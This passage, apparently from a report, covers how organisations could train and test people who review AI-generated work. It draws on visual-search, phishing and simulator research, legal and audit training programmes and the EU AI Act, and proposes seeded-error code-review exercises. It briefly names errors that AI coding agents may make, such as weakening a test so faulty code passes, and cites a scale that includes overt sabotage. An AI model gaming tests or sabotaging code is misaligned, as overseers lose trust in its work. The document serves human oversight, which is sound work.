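Officers also practise away from the checkpoint, on computers that show them X-ray images with known contents. In an experiment by McCarley, Kramer and colleagues (2004), *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening*, volunteers practised searching for knives in images of cluttered bags over five sessions, and their sensitivity improved. Their eye movements showed that they had become better at recognising a knife once they looked at it, but not at scanning the bags. They did worse when the researchers introduced knives of unfamiliar shapes.

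Koller, Hardmeier and colleagues (2008), in *Investigating training, transfer and viewpoint effects*, found that regular computer-based training also improved detection by working screeners over several months, including detection of new threats that resembled those used in training. Together, the two studies suggest that practice helps with new cases most when they look like old ones. A trainer should therefore include many forms of the same fault, such as a passing remark presented as a decision, an overruled judgment and a quotation from a dissent.

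Even people who recognise a threat easily may miss it if threats are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people search for tools among other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when one image in a hundred did. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found that newly trained airport screeners also missed more threats when threats were rare.

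Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) examined the cause in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, but their sensitivity did not fall. They resembled the cautious trainee in the first section who caught half the errors and seldom objected to sound work, so teaching them what knives look like would do little to help.

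Several attempts to make people less cautious about reporting targets failed, but a short period of retraining with common targets and full feedback worked. Afterwards, people remained readier to report a target even when targets were rare again and feedback had stopped. An employer could try giving reviewers similar short sessions with many faulty drafts between long periods of mostly sound work. This would lead to more false alarms, since the retraining did not make people better at telling targets from non-targets. The sessions took place in a laboratory, so they don't show how often someone who reviews contracts all year would need retraining.

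### Phishing tests that taught little

Planted tests can become common without teaching people much. Many employers send staff simulated phishing emails, which imitate messages that trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful links. An employee who clicks the link in a simulated email sees a page explaining the mistake.

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested phishing training at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. They randomly assigned more than 19,500 employees to different kinds of training or to none, and sent them ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months. Trained employees failed the simulations less often than untrained employees, but the difference was less than two percentage points. They also found no significant relationship between how recently employees had completed the annual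 security course and whether they clicked on a simulated phishing link.

One likely reason is that people hardly looked at the training. Most spent a minute or less on the page that appeared after they clicked. Those who completed an interactive version were less likely to fail later tests, but employees chose whether to finish it, so the ones who did may already have been more careful.

The exercise also lacked several parts of a practice environment. Employees did not have to give a verdict on each email, so somebody who never opened a message passed the test just like somebody who recognised the fraud. The training page appeared only after a mistake and interrupted people in the middle of other tasks. Ten emails in eight months is very little practice. The study is therefore good evidence against surprising busy people with an occasional planted error and a page of advice, but weaker evidence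 against scheduled sessions in which they judge many drafts and learn the answer each time.

The emails also differed greatly in difficulty. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about updating an Outlook password, while about 31% clicked on one about the hospital's vacation policy. An employer that sent the vacation email before a course and the password email after it would see a large drop in clicks even if nobody had learned anything. A firm that tests reviewers with seeded errors could make the same mistake unless the drafts in the later test are as hard as those in the earlier one.

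### Faults that nobody has foreseen

However much people train on known errors, they cannot practise on errors that nobody has discovered. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that automating an industrial process removes the ordinary work that keeps operators able to take over when the automation fails. She is best known for this observation, but she also argued that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and that even when engineers can predict a fault, they may not know how the system would behave if it happened.

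The events listed in 10 CFR 55.59 are all failures that somebody foresaw. Collections of language-model errors are limited in the same way. A trainer can include only errors that somebody has found or thought of, so the collection leaves out any kind that reviewers have always missed. Reviewers may need the most help with those errors, and a high score on the collection doesn't measure how well they would find them.

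Bainbridge concluded that simulators were still useful, as long as trainers taught general strategies instead of a specific response to each fault. Trainers can use a simulator to present a rare event that the trainee does not know about. The trainee then has to work out what is wrong, as she would with an unforeseen fault.

There is some evidence that such strategies help. In *Diagnosis of plant failures from a control panel*, Shepherd, Marshall and colleagues (1977) taught people to diagnose faults on a simulated control panel. One group learned rules for narrowing down the cause, another learned the theory of how the plant worked, and a third received neither. The groups did about equally well on faults they had already seen, but the group with the rules did best on new ones. A test limited to familiar faults would have missed this advantage.

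Airline training has often relied on predictable exercises. A 2013 NASA study, *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, presented pilots with emergencies both as scripted in common training exercises and in less predictable conditions. According to a summary by the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, the study found that responses practised in training may not generalise well to real flights. It recommended that pilots train with the automation off, so that they learn to identify a problem without an alert.

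In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, a small simulator study, Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues (2018) found that pilots who had practised with unpredictable and varied scenarios handled a later surprise better than pilots who had practised with predictable ones. The result supports varying the faults in a practice environment and not telling trainees which kind to expect.

These experiments answer only part of Bainbridge's objection. The test faults were new to the trainees, but the researchers had thought of them and could simulate them. The faults also occurred in the same kind of plant or aircraft the trainees had practised on. The evidence therefore supports varied practice as preparation for unfamiliar faults, but it can't show how people would cope with a fault that no expert had imagined.

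How much a general strategy helps the associate depends on whether the fault shows in the material she checks. If she reads each cited judgment to check whether it supports the statement in the draft, she can catch kinds of misrepresentation that her trainers never planted. But this would not reveal that the draft omits a judgment that defeats its main argument. To find that, she would have to research the question herself before relying on the draft's list of cases.

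## What organisations report and what the law requires

Law schools, employers and public agencies have begun to describe how they train juniors whose routine work is now automated. Most of these accounts come from the people who run or sell the training, and many are about using AI tools or talking to simulated people. One law-school exercise is closer to simulated review practice, because students search a faulty document and the instructor counts the errors they find.

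### A brief with planted errors

An instructor named Emily, in *Before You Trust the Output*, describes the Red Line Challenge, which she created for a Vanderbilt course on legal research with AI. Each student has 20 minutes to find and correct every error in a brief. This is what her students and some document-analysis software found:

| Kind of error | Number in the brief | Average found per student | Found by the software |
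|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citations | 5 | about 2 | 5 |
| Real cases misused | 5 | about 1 | 5 |
| Distorted legal doctrine | 1 | not reported | 0 |
| Facts the record does not support | about 5 | not reported | 0 |
| Problems of tone | a handful | not reported | 0 |

The average student found about three of the ten citation errors, while the software found all ten. The associate's citation checker in the first section could only confirm that a case existed, but these tools also caught real cases that the brief misused. One brief is not enough to show that they would do as well on others. If they did, a reviewer could spend less time on citations and more on doctrine and facts.

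The students' low scores may reflect the time limit as much as their skill, since 20 minutes is too short to open and read every case. Emily set the limit to make them feel the pressure of practice. She gives no count of false alarms. Her figures come from the exercise itself, with no second brief, so they show what students could find that day but not whether the exercise improved their skill.

In another of her exercises, students removed identifying details from a client's email before giving it to a public AI tool. They usually took out names and dates, but almost all left in details about the client's mental health and workplace. Emily had not thought to flag either as a risk. Trainers may therefore discover unforeseen kinds of error by looking at what trainees overlook.

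### Training in law firms

Law firms mention DepoSim more than any other simulator. It trains lawyers to take depositions, in which they question witnesses under oath before a trial. AI agents play the witness and other participants, and the lawyer receives feedback afterwards. Campisi's *A Different Kind of Pilot* names Orrick, Taft, Brownstein and Littler among the firms that train associates with it.

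Part of DepoSim's design could be useful for training people to review documents, although DepoSim itself does not do this. As Runyon explains in *How AI simulation could reshape legal training and education*, the simulated witness has a fixed set of true facts but considerable freedom in how to answer. The feedback can therefore point out a vague answer that the lawyer let pass. An exercise in reviewing drafts also needs a fixed set of facts, so that trainees can learn which errors they missed.

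The claims about DepoSim's benefits come from its makers. In 3 Geeks and Law Blog's *The Flight Simulator for Lawyers* (2026), Abdi Shayesteh, a co-founder of the training company AltaClaro, says the firms with the strongest results set aside working time for practice and combine AI feedback with mentoring. The advice is sensible, but he has a product to sell, and the account gives no measurements of those results.

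Other firms concentrate on AI tools. Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Ramps Up AI Training to Combat Breach Threats, Misuses* reports that Offit Kurman says all its attorneys have received AI training, including how to manage output safely. Factor, which has trained more than 3,000 lawyers, reports in Bloomberg Government's *We Trained 3,000 Lawyers in Generative AI. Here's What We Learned* (2026) that less than a third of the legal teams it surveyed are very confident using AI for legal work. Neither attendance nor confidence shows whether a lawyer can find a misused judgment.

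Ropes & Gray and Latham & Watkins are giving up some short-term billable revenue to train first-year associates in AI, according to *Two Big Law firms unveil AI-specific training for first-year associates* (Karabin, 2025).

Firms can also keep juniors working without AI. In NYSBA's *Managing Partners Underscore That Training and Oversight Are Critical*, one managing partner says his firm prohibits new lawyers from using AI tools. Another firm gives applicants a realistic set of facts and 24 hours to identify the legal issues. It asks them to certify that they did not use generative AI, but has to take their word for it. After they are hired, a senior attorney reviews their work every day for about six to 12 months. This is close to traditional apprenticeship and should preserve much of what juniors used to learn.

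Law schools are trying similar combinations. Cooley's *AI Tests Lawyers’ Will to Keep Training the Models in Our Minds* (2026) praises the University of Chicago Law School for pairing device-free foundation courses with instruction in AI. Thomson Reuters reports that Northeastern's law school guarantees its students nearly a year of full-time legal work before they graduate. Its institute also wants licensing to require supervised practice after graduation.

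Lucie Allen of Barbri, whose checklist appeared in the first section, also proposes that juniors submit a "judgment memo" with their work. As Runyon describes it, juniors would state in the memo where they used AI, what they questioned and how they identified any errors. A supervisor could learn a lot about a junior's reasoning from this, but would still need another way to find the errors that the junior missed.

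Martin (2026), in *The AI Law Professor*, rejects the idea that lawyers face a training crisis. He calls it a "category error" because it assumes that AI will simply replace existing tasks rather than change the nature of legal work, and he points to new jobs such as AI compliance specialist. Those jobs may well employ juniors, but somebody in them will presumably still have to judge whether a machine's work is right.

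### Accounting firms and banks

KPMG plans to have AI agents, rather than people, do routine audit testing of things like payroll and revenue contracts, according to Controllers Council's *Why Audit Firms Are Rewriting the Role of the Modern Accountant*. Human auditors would review the tests. In AB magazine's *Audit's not-so-secret agents*, Marc Welters, who chairs the Dutch professional body for IT auditors, expects junior staff to spend more time judging machine-generated findings and less time doing the procedures they once learned from.

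PwC began a pilot for new US associates in October 2025. Bloomberg Tax's *PwC Coaches New Tax Associates on AI Tools in US Training Effort* (2025) describes it, drawing on an interview with two of the firm's leaders. About 380 tax staff took part. In one exercise, they used AI to analyse a fictional financial company, decide which tax services it needed and present the results. In another, they planned a theme-park visit, and an AI system evaluated their answers.

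These exercises taught people to produce work with AI. PwC's leaders did not describe any in which associates had to find known errors. Krishnan Chandrasekhar, who leads the US tax practice, acknowledged that people had learned from the repetitive tasks AI now does, and that the firm was still working out how to replace them. When asked how they would recognise success, he and his colleague mentioned better processes and innovation. Chandrasekhar wanted the output to be "perfectly verifiable", but neither proposed measuring whether associates could verify it.

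PwC Australia has announced a three-day programme with simulation exercises for graduates who join from 2027. PwC Australia's *New immersive AI experience for graduates* (2026) stresses human oversight and critical thinking but does not describe what the simulations contain.

Bank of America has gone further in presenting simulation as a replacement for lost experience. Josh Bronstein, its head of global talent, says in McKinsey Quarterly's *Building expertise in the age of AI* that junior bankers need simulated experience to gain the judgment they once would have developed through first-year tasks. Catalini and colleagues model the same substitution. The bank's account does not make clear whether juniors practise reviewing machine output, and it includes no estimate of how much of the lost experience the simulations replace.

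### A simulator for bank examiners

Public agencies have a similar problem when they train bank examiners. *The Dojo*, by a writer using the username mhsu2112, presents two prototype simulators for junior examiners, made as a personal experiment. The author reports having once led an examination of five large investment banks for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator.

Both teach examiners to inspect a bank's value-at-risk model, which estimates a trading loss the bank should rarely exceed. In the first, also called the Dojo, a fictional bank bases its estimate on only 12 months of data, so a calm year could make its positions look safer than they are. The trainee picks the model's main weaknesses from a list of plausible options and gets feedback from a simulated boss. She then interviews the bank's head of market risk, who avoids some questions.

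This resembles a review exercise because the trainee has to find a weakness in somebody else's work. But she knows before she starts that the model has weaknesses, and in an on-screen note her boss tells her to watch for subjects the risk manager steers away from. An examiner at a real bank gets neither clue. The second prototype, Project Asterion, has less story and covers more of the examination process.

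The author built both in a day and a half with two AI models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4. The first request contained no rules or examination manuals, and the models looked up the procedures themselves. Simulators may now be quick to make, but an expert still needs to verify the answers, or trainees could learn the models' mistakes. The author, who has the experience to judge, found the Dojo realistic but reports no test with junior examiners.

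### What consultants recommend

*CHROs Must Accelerate Learning and Development* (2026), a press release from the research and advisory company Gartner, recommends that employers "explore" practice environments powered by generative AI. These environments are for early-career staff in jobs that depend on judgment, who may struggle to assess AI output. Gartner also recommends forums where these employees can learn from one another and regular access to experienced colleagues. It predicts that overreliance on AI will make decisions worse at 30% of enterprises by 2030, but offers no evidence that practice environments would prevent this.

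McKinsey Quarterly recommends what it calls the answer-key model, in which an employee attempts a task first, an AI system grades the attempt, and a manager discusses the differences with the employee. At one real estate firm, junior employees walked through neighbourhoods and wrote their own market assessments before comparing them with an AI agent's. Attempting the task first is sound, for the reasons given in the section on how practice could teach people to check.

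The weakness of this approach is that the correct answers are supplied by the kind of system the employee may later have to check, whereas in simulated practice somebody has verified them. McKinsey Quarterly treats a shrinking gap between the employee's work and the AI's as direct evidence of growing judgment. But if the AI is wrong about ten of 100 cases, an employee who agrees with it on all 100 has closed the gap completely and made the same ten mistakes. The manager might notice some of them, but only by checking the AI's answers independently.

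The article supports its advice with studies of medical training. In one, first-year students answered AI-generated case questions and received automated feedback over five days. They then outperformed second-year students at the diagnoses they had practised, and still did so two weeks later. This is better evidence than most employers offer because it includes a comparison and a delayed test. However, the study measured diagnosis, and finding faults in a finished diagnosis may require additional skills.

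Two senior engineers at Microsoft, Mark Russinovich and Scott Hanselman, propose that software companies give the mentor a larger role. According to McKinsey Quarterly, they want a senior engineer to work with a small group of juniors and AI tools, and to observe what the juniors accept, reject and misjudge. The mentor could immediately correct a poor habit such as trusting tests that the AI wrote. But neither the mentor nor the junior would know in advance where the errors were, and both could miss the same one, as Levin and the maintainer did with the Linux kernel change.

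### Competence under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains three duties relevant to reviewers' competence. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened one of them and postponed the other two. The Act calls companies that develop AI systems "providers" and organisations that use them "deployers".

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Take measures to support the development of staff's AI literacy | Since 2 February 2025, with the present wording since 27 July 2026 |
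| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Enable overseers to understand and monitor the system | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

The 2027 date applies to high-risk uses listed in the Act, in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. The 2028 date applies to AI in certain regulated products. Operators of a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date have these duties only if its design later changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

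Article 4 used to require organisations to ensure that their staff were AI literate. The European Union changed this because it considered the strict duty unsuitable for some organisations and burdensome for smaller ones. Under the new wording, nobody has to guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". An employer could therefore probably comply by offering a suitable course, even if the people who took it became no better at finding errors.

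Article 14 is more demanding. As activeMind.legal quotes it, overseers must be able to monitor a system to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Bahner and colleagues' experiment on misses suggests that awareness alone may not help much.

For some products, the Commission may limit the requirements of Article 14 where other EU law gives equivalent protection. It cannot use that power to limit Article 26. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the 2026 amendments did not change Article 26's wording on competence. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers also remain free to organise their own resources when they carry out the oversight measures a provider has specified.

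Neither article prescribes a way to prove competence. An employer might point to a certificate, years of experience or results from a test with seeded errors, and the Act does not specify which would be enough. US reactor operators, by contrast, have to pass an operating test every year. The amended Act lists Article 26 among the subjects of the Commission's future guidelines, which could clarify what proof is enough.

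The associate's drafting tool would probably not count as high-risk even in the EU, because the Act's category for the administration of justice mainly concerns tools used by courts. Her firm would then have only the duty in Article 4. In the United States, she has her own professional duties. White & Case's *Verify, Guide, Train* (2026) cites an American Bar Association opinion that lawyers must review AI output before submitting it to a court, check the citations and correct errors of fact and law. Many courts also require lawyers to sign certifications about AI-generated material. Signing makes the associate responsible for the motion, whether or not she can recognise its faults.

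### What nobody has measured

None of the organisations reports comparing its trainees with similar people who did not take the training, or testing trainees later on whether they could find errors in unfamiliar work without help. The programmes may still be effective, but a firm choosing between DepoSim, a ban on AI for new lawyers and two days of instruction in AI tools has no results showing which one produces better reviewers.

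Some employers have had a convenient chance to test whether their training works. PwC started its pilot nine months before the planned full rollout, so it could have given the same faulty tax documents to associates who had attended the training and to those still waiting for it.

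## How to build a training programme and test whether it works

Suppose an online payments company has AI agents write most of its code. It takes on 20 reviewers a year, and a team of senior engineers wants to train them before they approve changes to the live system. Evidence supports some of the team's design choices, though much of it comes from experiments on AI reviewers rather than people. Other choices are reasonable guesses, which the team should be quicker to abandon if they don't work.

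The course covers only the review of finished changes. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed also oversaw agents by configuring them in advance, planning with them and watching them work. Practice on finished changes would not teach those tasks.

### Choosing the errors

The team first lists errors that could do serious harm and that its automatic tests would probably miss. Examples are charging a customer twice after a failed connection, showing one customer another's records, and weakening a test so that faulty code passes. Ranking errors by harm is a reasonable guess, since nobody has compared courses built on different lists. There is better evidence for covering every important class of error, because the students who had seen AFIRA miss faults did not become more careful about its diagnoses.

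Published records can help the team choose practice cases. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by agents. Projects accepted 84% of those that changed documentation, but only 64% of bug fixes and 55% of changes meant to improve performance. The team might therefore draw more of its cases from bug fixes and performance work. Acceptance rates are only a rough guide, because maintainers also reject sound changes and accept faulty ones.

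The company's own incident reports, reversed changes and review comments are more useful, because they show what its agents get wrong in its code. They leave out errors that nobody noticed, so a senior engineer also inspects a random sample of 200 recently accepted changes. The sample gives a rough estimate of how often live changes are faulty. If the engineer finds four faulty changes, the estimate is 2%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 5%.

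### Planting variants and settling the answers

Each real error can provide the pattern for several practice cases. An engineer takes a change that the team has verified and makes the same kind of mistake somewhere else in it. According to *BugGen* (2025), engineers who plant bugs in hardware designs by hand tend to choose the parts they know best, where existing checks are already concentrated. To counter this, the team picks the location and class of error at random before anyone starts writing the case, though this remedy is a guess.

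Planted errors may also be too easy to find. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 language models review two versions of each of 42 hardware designs, one with a real error made by a code-writing model and the other with a small artificial error. The models missed the real error in 28 of 504 reviews and the artificial one in only 9 of 504. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) found no evidence that experts could reliably distinguish its planted bugs from natural ones, but the bugs it used for comparison came from a collection that it describes as synthetic, so this is weak evidence that planted bugs are realistic. Errors that look equally natural can also differ in how hard they are to find.

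One way to get realistic errors is to give an agent an ordinary task and collect the mistakes it makes. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) told an agent to add a feature to a program and kept the result if it broke an existing test. The changes containing these accidental errors spanned 4.2 files on average, compared with 1.3 when the researchers asked the agent to plant a bug. The mix of accidental errors was also closer to that in real projects.

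The team can adapt this method by hiding some of its tests from both the agent and the trainee, and keeping only the errors that the hidden tests alone reveal, because automatic tests should catch any error that breaks an existing test before it reaches a human reviewer. Pădurean and colleagues also used hidden tests to confirm that their planted bugs broke the program. The evidence for using accidental errors comes from training and testing models, and it is only a reasonable guess that people would learn more from them too.

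Some variants will still be unsuitable. *RXSynth* (2026), which generates faulty Java code from real bugs and their fixes, notes that a program with a genuine defect can still be a poor training example if it differs too much from real code. *BuggyMLE* (2026) rates the realism of planted errors from 1, for overt sabotage with invented comments to justify it, to 5, for errors that resemble honest mistakes. The team could use the same scale and discard anything below 4, although that cut-off is a guess.

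Two engineers then review each case independently to settle the correct answer, without knowing whether the case contains a planted error, and a third resolves any disagreement. Mahmud provides good evidence that answers need this scrutiny. Six of the 120 designs that Mahmud first classed as faulty turned out to work correctly, and had failed their tests only because of how the simulator behaved. Those six accounted for half of the errors that the models had seemed to miss.

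Supposedly sound cases can be wrong too. All 12 models rejected one design that Mahmud had classed as correct, because the design's specification did not match the reference version. If a trainee objects to a supposedly sound change for a reason the experts had not considered, the team should reopen the case.

### Ordering the cases

The team tries every case on a few experienced reviewers and starts trainees on the cases that most of those reviewers solve. Difficulty varies a lot even among similar errors, so engineers' guesses about it may be wrong. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), 81% of participants found one kind of planted vulnerability and 40% found another. In *Less is More* (2022), the figures for two planted vulnerabilities were 53% and 37%. These results support trying the cases out first, but starting trainees on the easier ones rests on a reasonable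 guess.

The team also varies where the error appears. In *First Come First Served* (2022), developers were less likely to find one of two planted defects when its file came last in the review. File order had no significant effect on whether they found the other defect. If the team always planted errors near the start, trainees might learn to skim the end, where they may already be less attentive.

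### Feedback on the verdict and the evidence

The trainee gives a verdict, marks where any fault is and explains it before seeing the answer. The explanation matters because people can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. One of Mahmud's models rejected 74% of the faulty designs but correctly explained what was wrong with only 41%. A team that scored only verdicts would overestimate a trainee with the same results.

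Feedback and guidance should refer to the code in front of the trainee. Zhang, Roy and Arnaoudova (2025), in *Context-Specific Instruction*, tested this with 44 computer science students, who looked for one planted fault in each program. One group received no instructions, another received general advice, and a third received concrete steps for any program. The fourth received steps with examples from the particular code. After one session, the fourth group located 80% of the faults, compared with 20% to 44% for the others. It still located 80% in a test after a three-week break.

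Each group had about 11 students, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The students also knew that every program contained exactly one fault, so they did not have to decide whether a program had a fault. The result therefore supports specific guidance only for locating a fault.

A checklist could help beginners at first. Reviewers in *Less is More* were more likely to find both vulnerabilities if they had instructions to look for security problems. The experiment only measured what they found while they had the instructions, so it doesn't show that they learned to find such problems without them. The team withdraws the checklist after a few sessions, guessing that this will help the skill last.

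The practice environment also records which files, tests and documents the trainee opened. If she approves a change that charges customers twice, for example, the feedback could show that she never opened the company's rules for retrying a failed payment, then display the rule that the change breaks.

Feedback of this kind is also a reasonable guess, but *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* found that feedback on people's eye movements did not improve their searching. A list of unopened files might be just as ineffective, so the feedback should explain what the missing evidence would have shown. It should also ask about the evidence she did open, since some students in the AutoCAMS experiments opened the right readings and still did not notice what they showed.

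Each exercise ends with the corrected code. An eLearning Industry article recommends ending with the right answer so that trainees don't remember the wrong one as correct. This is a practitioner's opinion rather than a research finding, but following it takes almost no effort.

### Replacing stale errors

According to the same article, planted errors go out of date as the tools change. Twice a year, and whenever the company adopts a new agent, the team gives the current agent new tasks and compares its errors with those in the collection. The team removes errors that the agent no longer makes, unless they would be disastrous if they came back. Xu and Wu found that model updates both remove and add errors, which supports replacing the planted errors regularly, but the twice-yearly schedule is a guess.

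The team keeps a small set of test cases unchanged and secret so that it can compare one year's trainees with the next. If trainees suddenly do much better on one of these cases than on others like it, somebody has probably passed on the answer.

### How many practice cases should be faulty

Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of sound work. This is what happens when she reviews 1,000 changes:

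| | Half are faulty | 2% are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes she flags | 450 | 18 |
| Sound changes she flags | 50 | 98 |
| Share of her alarms that are right | 90% | about 16% |
| Faulty changes she approves | 50 | 2 |

Her skill is the same in both columns. Her objections are nearly always right in practice sessions, where half the cases are faulty, but about five out of six are wrong in live work, where 2% of changes are faulty. Her colleagues may then start to ignore her objections.

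She could demand stronger evidence before she objects. If she wrongly flagged only 1% of sound changes, she would catch about 59% of faults under the signal detection model. In 1,000 live changes, she would raise about 10 false alarms instead of 98, but find 12 of the 20 faults instead of 18. With the lower threshold, she raises about 14 extra false alarms for each extra fault she finds. The lower threshold is worthwhile if missing a fault does more than 14 times as much harm as investigating a false alarm, which is plausible for a double charge but not for a badly named variable.

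People's thresholds can carry over from one session to the next. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, analysed the decisions of several hundred volunteers who judged whether pictures of skin showed cancer or a harmless mole. In each block of 80 pictures, either 50% or 20% showed cancer. After a block with feedback on every answer, people were more willing to report cancer in the next block if 50% of the pictures had shown cancer, and less willing if 20% had. Their ability to tell cancers from harmless moles hardly changed.

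The effect showed no sign of fading over delays of up to several days. Blocks without feedback had no significant effect on the next block. Trainees who practise with feedback on work in which half the items are faulty may therefore carry a habit of objecting into live reviews, where they seldom learn whether they were right. Wolfe cautions that nobody has tested whether the effect carries over from training to a real job.

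Rare errors have the opposite effect, as in the earlier experiments on rare targets. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. They confirmed that when targets are rare, people's threshold for reporting one rises by an average of 1.80 standard deviations, without a significant change in sensitivity. The shift was larger when people received feedback after every answer, probably because the feedback kept confirming that there was nothing to find. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so 1.80 may be too high.

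The team therefore teaches trainees what faults look like in sessions where half the changes are faulty and feedback is immediate. Towards the end of the course, it adds sessions in which about one change in ten is faulty, gives feedback only after each session, and tells trainees that faults will be rarer still in live work. Research on rare targets supports separating these two kinds of session, but the exact rates are a guess. A session at the live rate of 2% would contain one fault in every 50 changes, which is too few for trainees to learn much from.

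Planting extra faults in live work is another way to make faults less rare, but it may be no better than adding a second reviewer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases with known cancers did not improve sensitivity compared with screening images twice.

### Testing reviewers with and without the checker

The company also uses an AI review tool that comments on every change. Gan and Gan propose a way to measure how well reviewers would manage if such a tool failed. The team first specifies which errors people must catch and what evidence they would still have. For instance, if the ordinary tests would still run, trainees can use them during the assessment.

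The test cases have to be new to the trainees, with answers that experts have settled independently. They should also resemble the work the trainees would face if the tool failed. If the tool is likely to fail on code written in an unfamiliar framework, a test on familiar code would be too easy.

Reviewers check some changes with the tool and equally difficult ones without it, and the team counts both misses and false alarms. In Gan and Gan's simulations, the intermediate checker raises the detection rate from 50.0% to 91.1%. These rates give values of 1.645 and 2.993 for d′, a measure of sensitivity. The checker therefore adds 6.25 to d′ squared, which rises from 2.71 to 8.96.

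The team also scores the tool alone on the same changes. If the tool's squared d′ is well above 6.25, the reviewers are not getting everything they could from it. They may be deferring to it, or it may mostly find errors they would have found anyway. A tool that reports only "pass" or "fail" also discards some of its evidence. Repeating this test on recent work can show that the tool has got worse before anyone declares it broken.

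Suppose the company wants reviewers to catch 90% of errors without the checker while wrongly flagging 5% of sound changes. The two z values are 1.28 and −1.645, so the reviewers need a d′ of about 2.93. Those in the illustration, who catch only half of the errors without the checker, fall far short of that.

A test of reasonable length gives only an approximate answer. With 100 faulty and 100 sound changes, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25 for reviewers who catch half of the errors and about 0.27 for those who reach the target. For a measured d′ of 1.645, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.15 to 2.14, which corresponds to catching between 31% and 69% of errors at a 5% false-alarm rate. Using 400 sound changes instead of 100 would reduce the standard error to 0.16, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of false alarms.

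### How much skill to keep in reserve

Passing the test once is not enough if skill fades before new training can help. In Gan and Gan's reserve example, reviewers lose 10% of their skill each period and wait four periods for new training, so they have to start with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.372, times the skill required. If each period is a month, the company can use this to set its own target.

On Gan and Gan's scale, a d′ of 2.93 corresponds to 8.31 units of skill (its square, less the 0.25 of an untrained person), so the company's reviewers need about 11.4 units when the tool fails. This means they must catch about 96% of errors at the start to be able to catch 90% in the fourth month. If they started at 90%, they would catch about 81% by then.

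The company would need less in reserve if the failure were shorter or if new reviewers were about to finish their training. Checking everything by hand during the failure might also keep people in practice.

The 10% and the four months are assumptions, so the team has to measure its own figures. It can use training records to find how long new reviewers take to become competent, and retests after periods with little practice to find how fast skill fades. However, one test of 200 changes is too imprecise to detect a month's loss. In Gan and Gan's illustration, the loss over one period is 0.37 units of squared d′, while the standard error of such a test is about 0.8. The team would have to combine many reviewers' results or wait longer between tests.

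Gan and Gan suggest maintaining the reserve by adapting the rules for reactor operators. Reviewers would do a minimum number of unaided checks, take regular unaided tests, and work under supervision if they fell below the minimum. Nobody has tested this arrangement with people who review code.

### A trial of simulation and supervised work

None of these measurements shows whether simulation teaches review better than ordinary supervision does. To find out, the company could randomly assign new reviewers to one of three kinds of training, each lasting 40 hours over eight weeks:

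- simulation, in which they review practice changes with known answers;
- supervised real work, in which they review live changes and a senior engineer checks and discusses every verdict;
- both, with 20 hours of each.

Every group trains for the same number of hours, because a group that trained for longer would have an unfair advantage. A qualified reviewer approves every live change, whichever group the trainee is in. All trainees take the same test before training starts, and the people running the trial record how much reviewing each trainee does outside the training.

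The main test takes place six months after the training, without the AI review tool. A test in the final week could not show whether the skill lasts, though it would be easier to organise. The organisers decide in advance that the main result will be d′ on kinds of error that the simulation never included. They could choose two of the company's eight error classes at random and leave them out of the practice cases. Trainees may still encounter those classes in real work, so supervisors record the faults each trainee sees.

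The test should include natural errors as well as planted ones. Otherwise, people who trained on the simulator might do better because they had learned how the engineers plant faults. The test should also include changes written by an agent that no trainee has worked with, to distinguish better judgment from knowledge of one agent's habits. The experts who mark the explanations must not know which training each person received.

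The analysis counts everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, including people who skipped sessions. If the weakest trainees dropped out of one group and the organisers excluded them, that group's training would look more effective than it was.

This trial is too large for one company. It needs about 70 people in each of its three groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two of them as large as Fan and Chang's 0.48 standard deviations. That is 210 people in total, or a year's recruits from ten or eleven companies of this size. Detecting a smaller difference would require more people.

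Inspecting the trainees' live work afterwards would be a more direct test, but it would take a great deal of expert time. If each of the 70 people in a group approved 100 changes, experts would have 7,000 changes to inspect, which would take 3,500 hours per group at half an hour each. If 2% of those changes had been faulty before review, that would be only 140 faulty changes.

All three groups receive training, so the trial can't show whether either kind is better than learning unsupervised on the job. Companies could add a fourth group that starts training six months later, provided those recruits don't approve changes alone in the meantime.

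Gan and Gan propose a different study to test whether using a checker causes people to lose skill. Teams would receive the checker in random order, so that at any time some would have used it for longer than others. The researchers would repeatedly test everyone without the checker. They could also randomly assign some teams to extra training, to see whether it prevented any decline.

### What the programme costs

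Expert time is likely to be the largest cost. As eLearning Industry's article points out, a convincing wrong answer is harder to write than a right one, and both the writer and the reviewer need to know the subject well.

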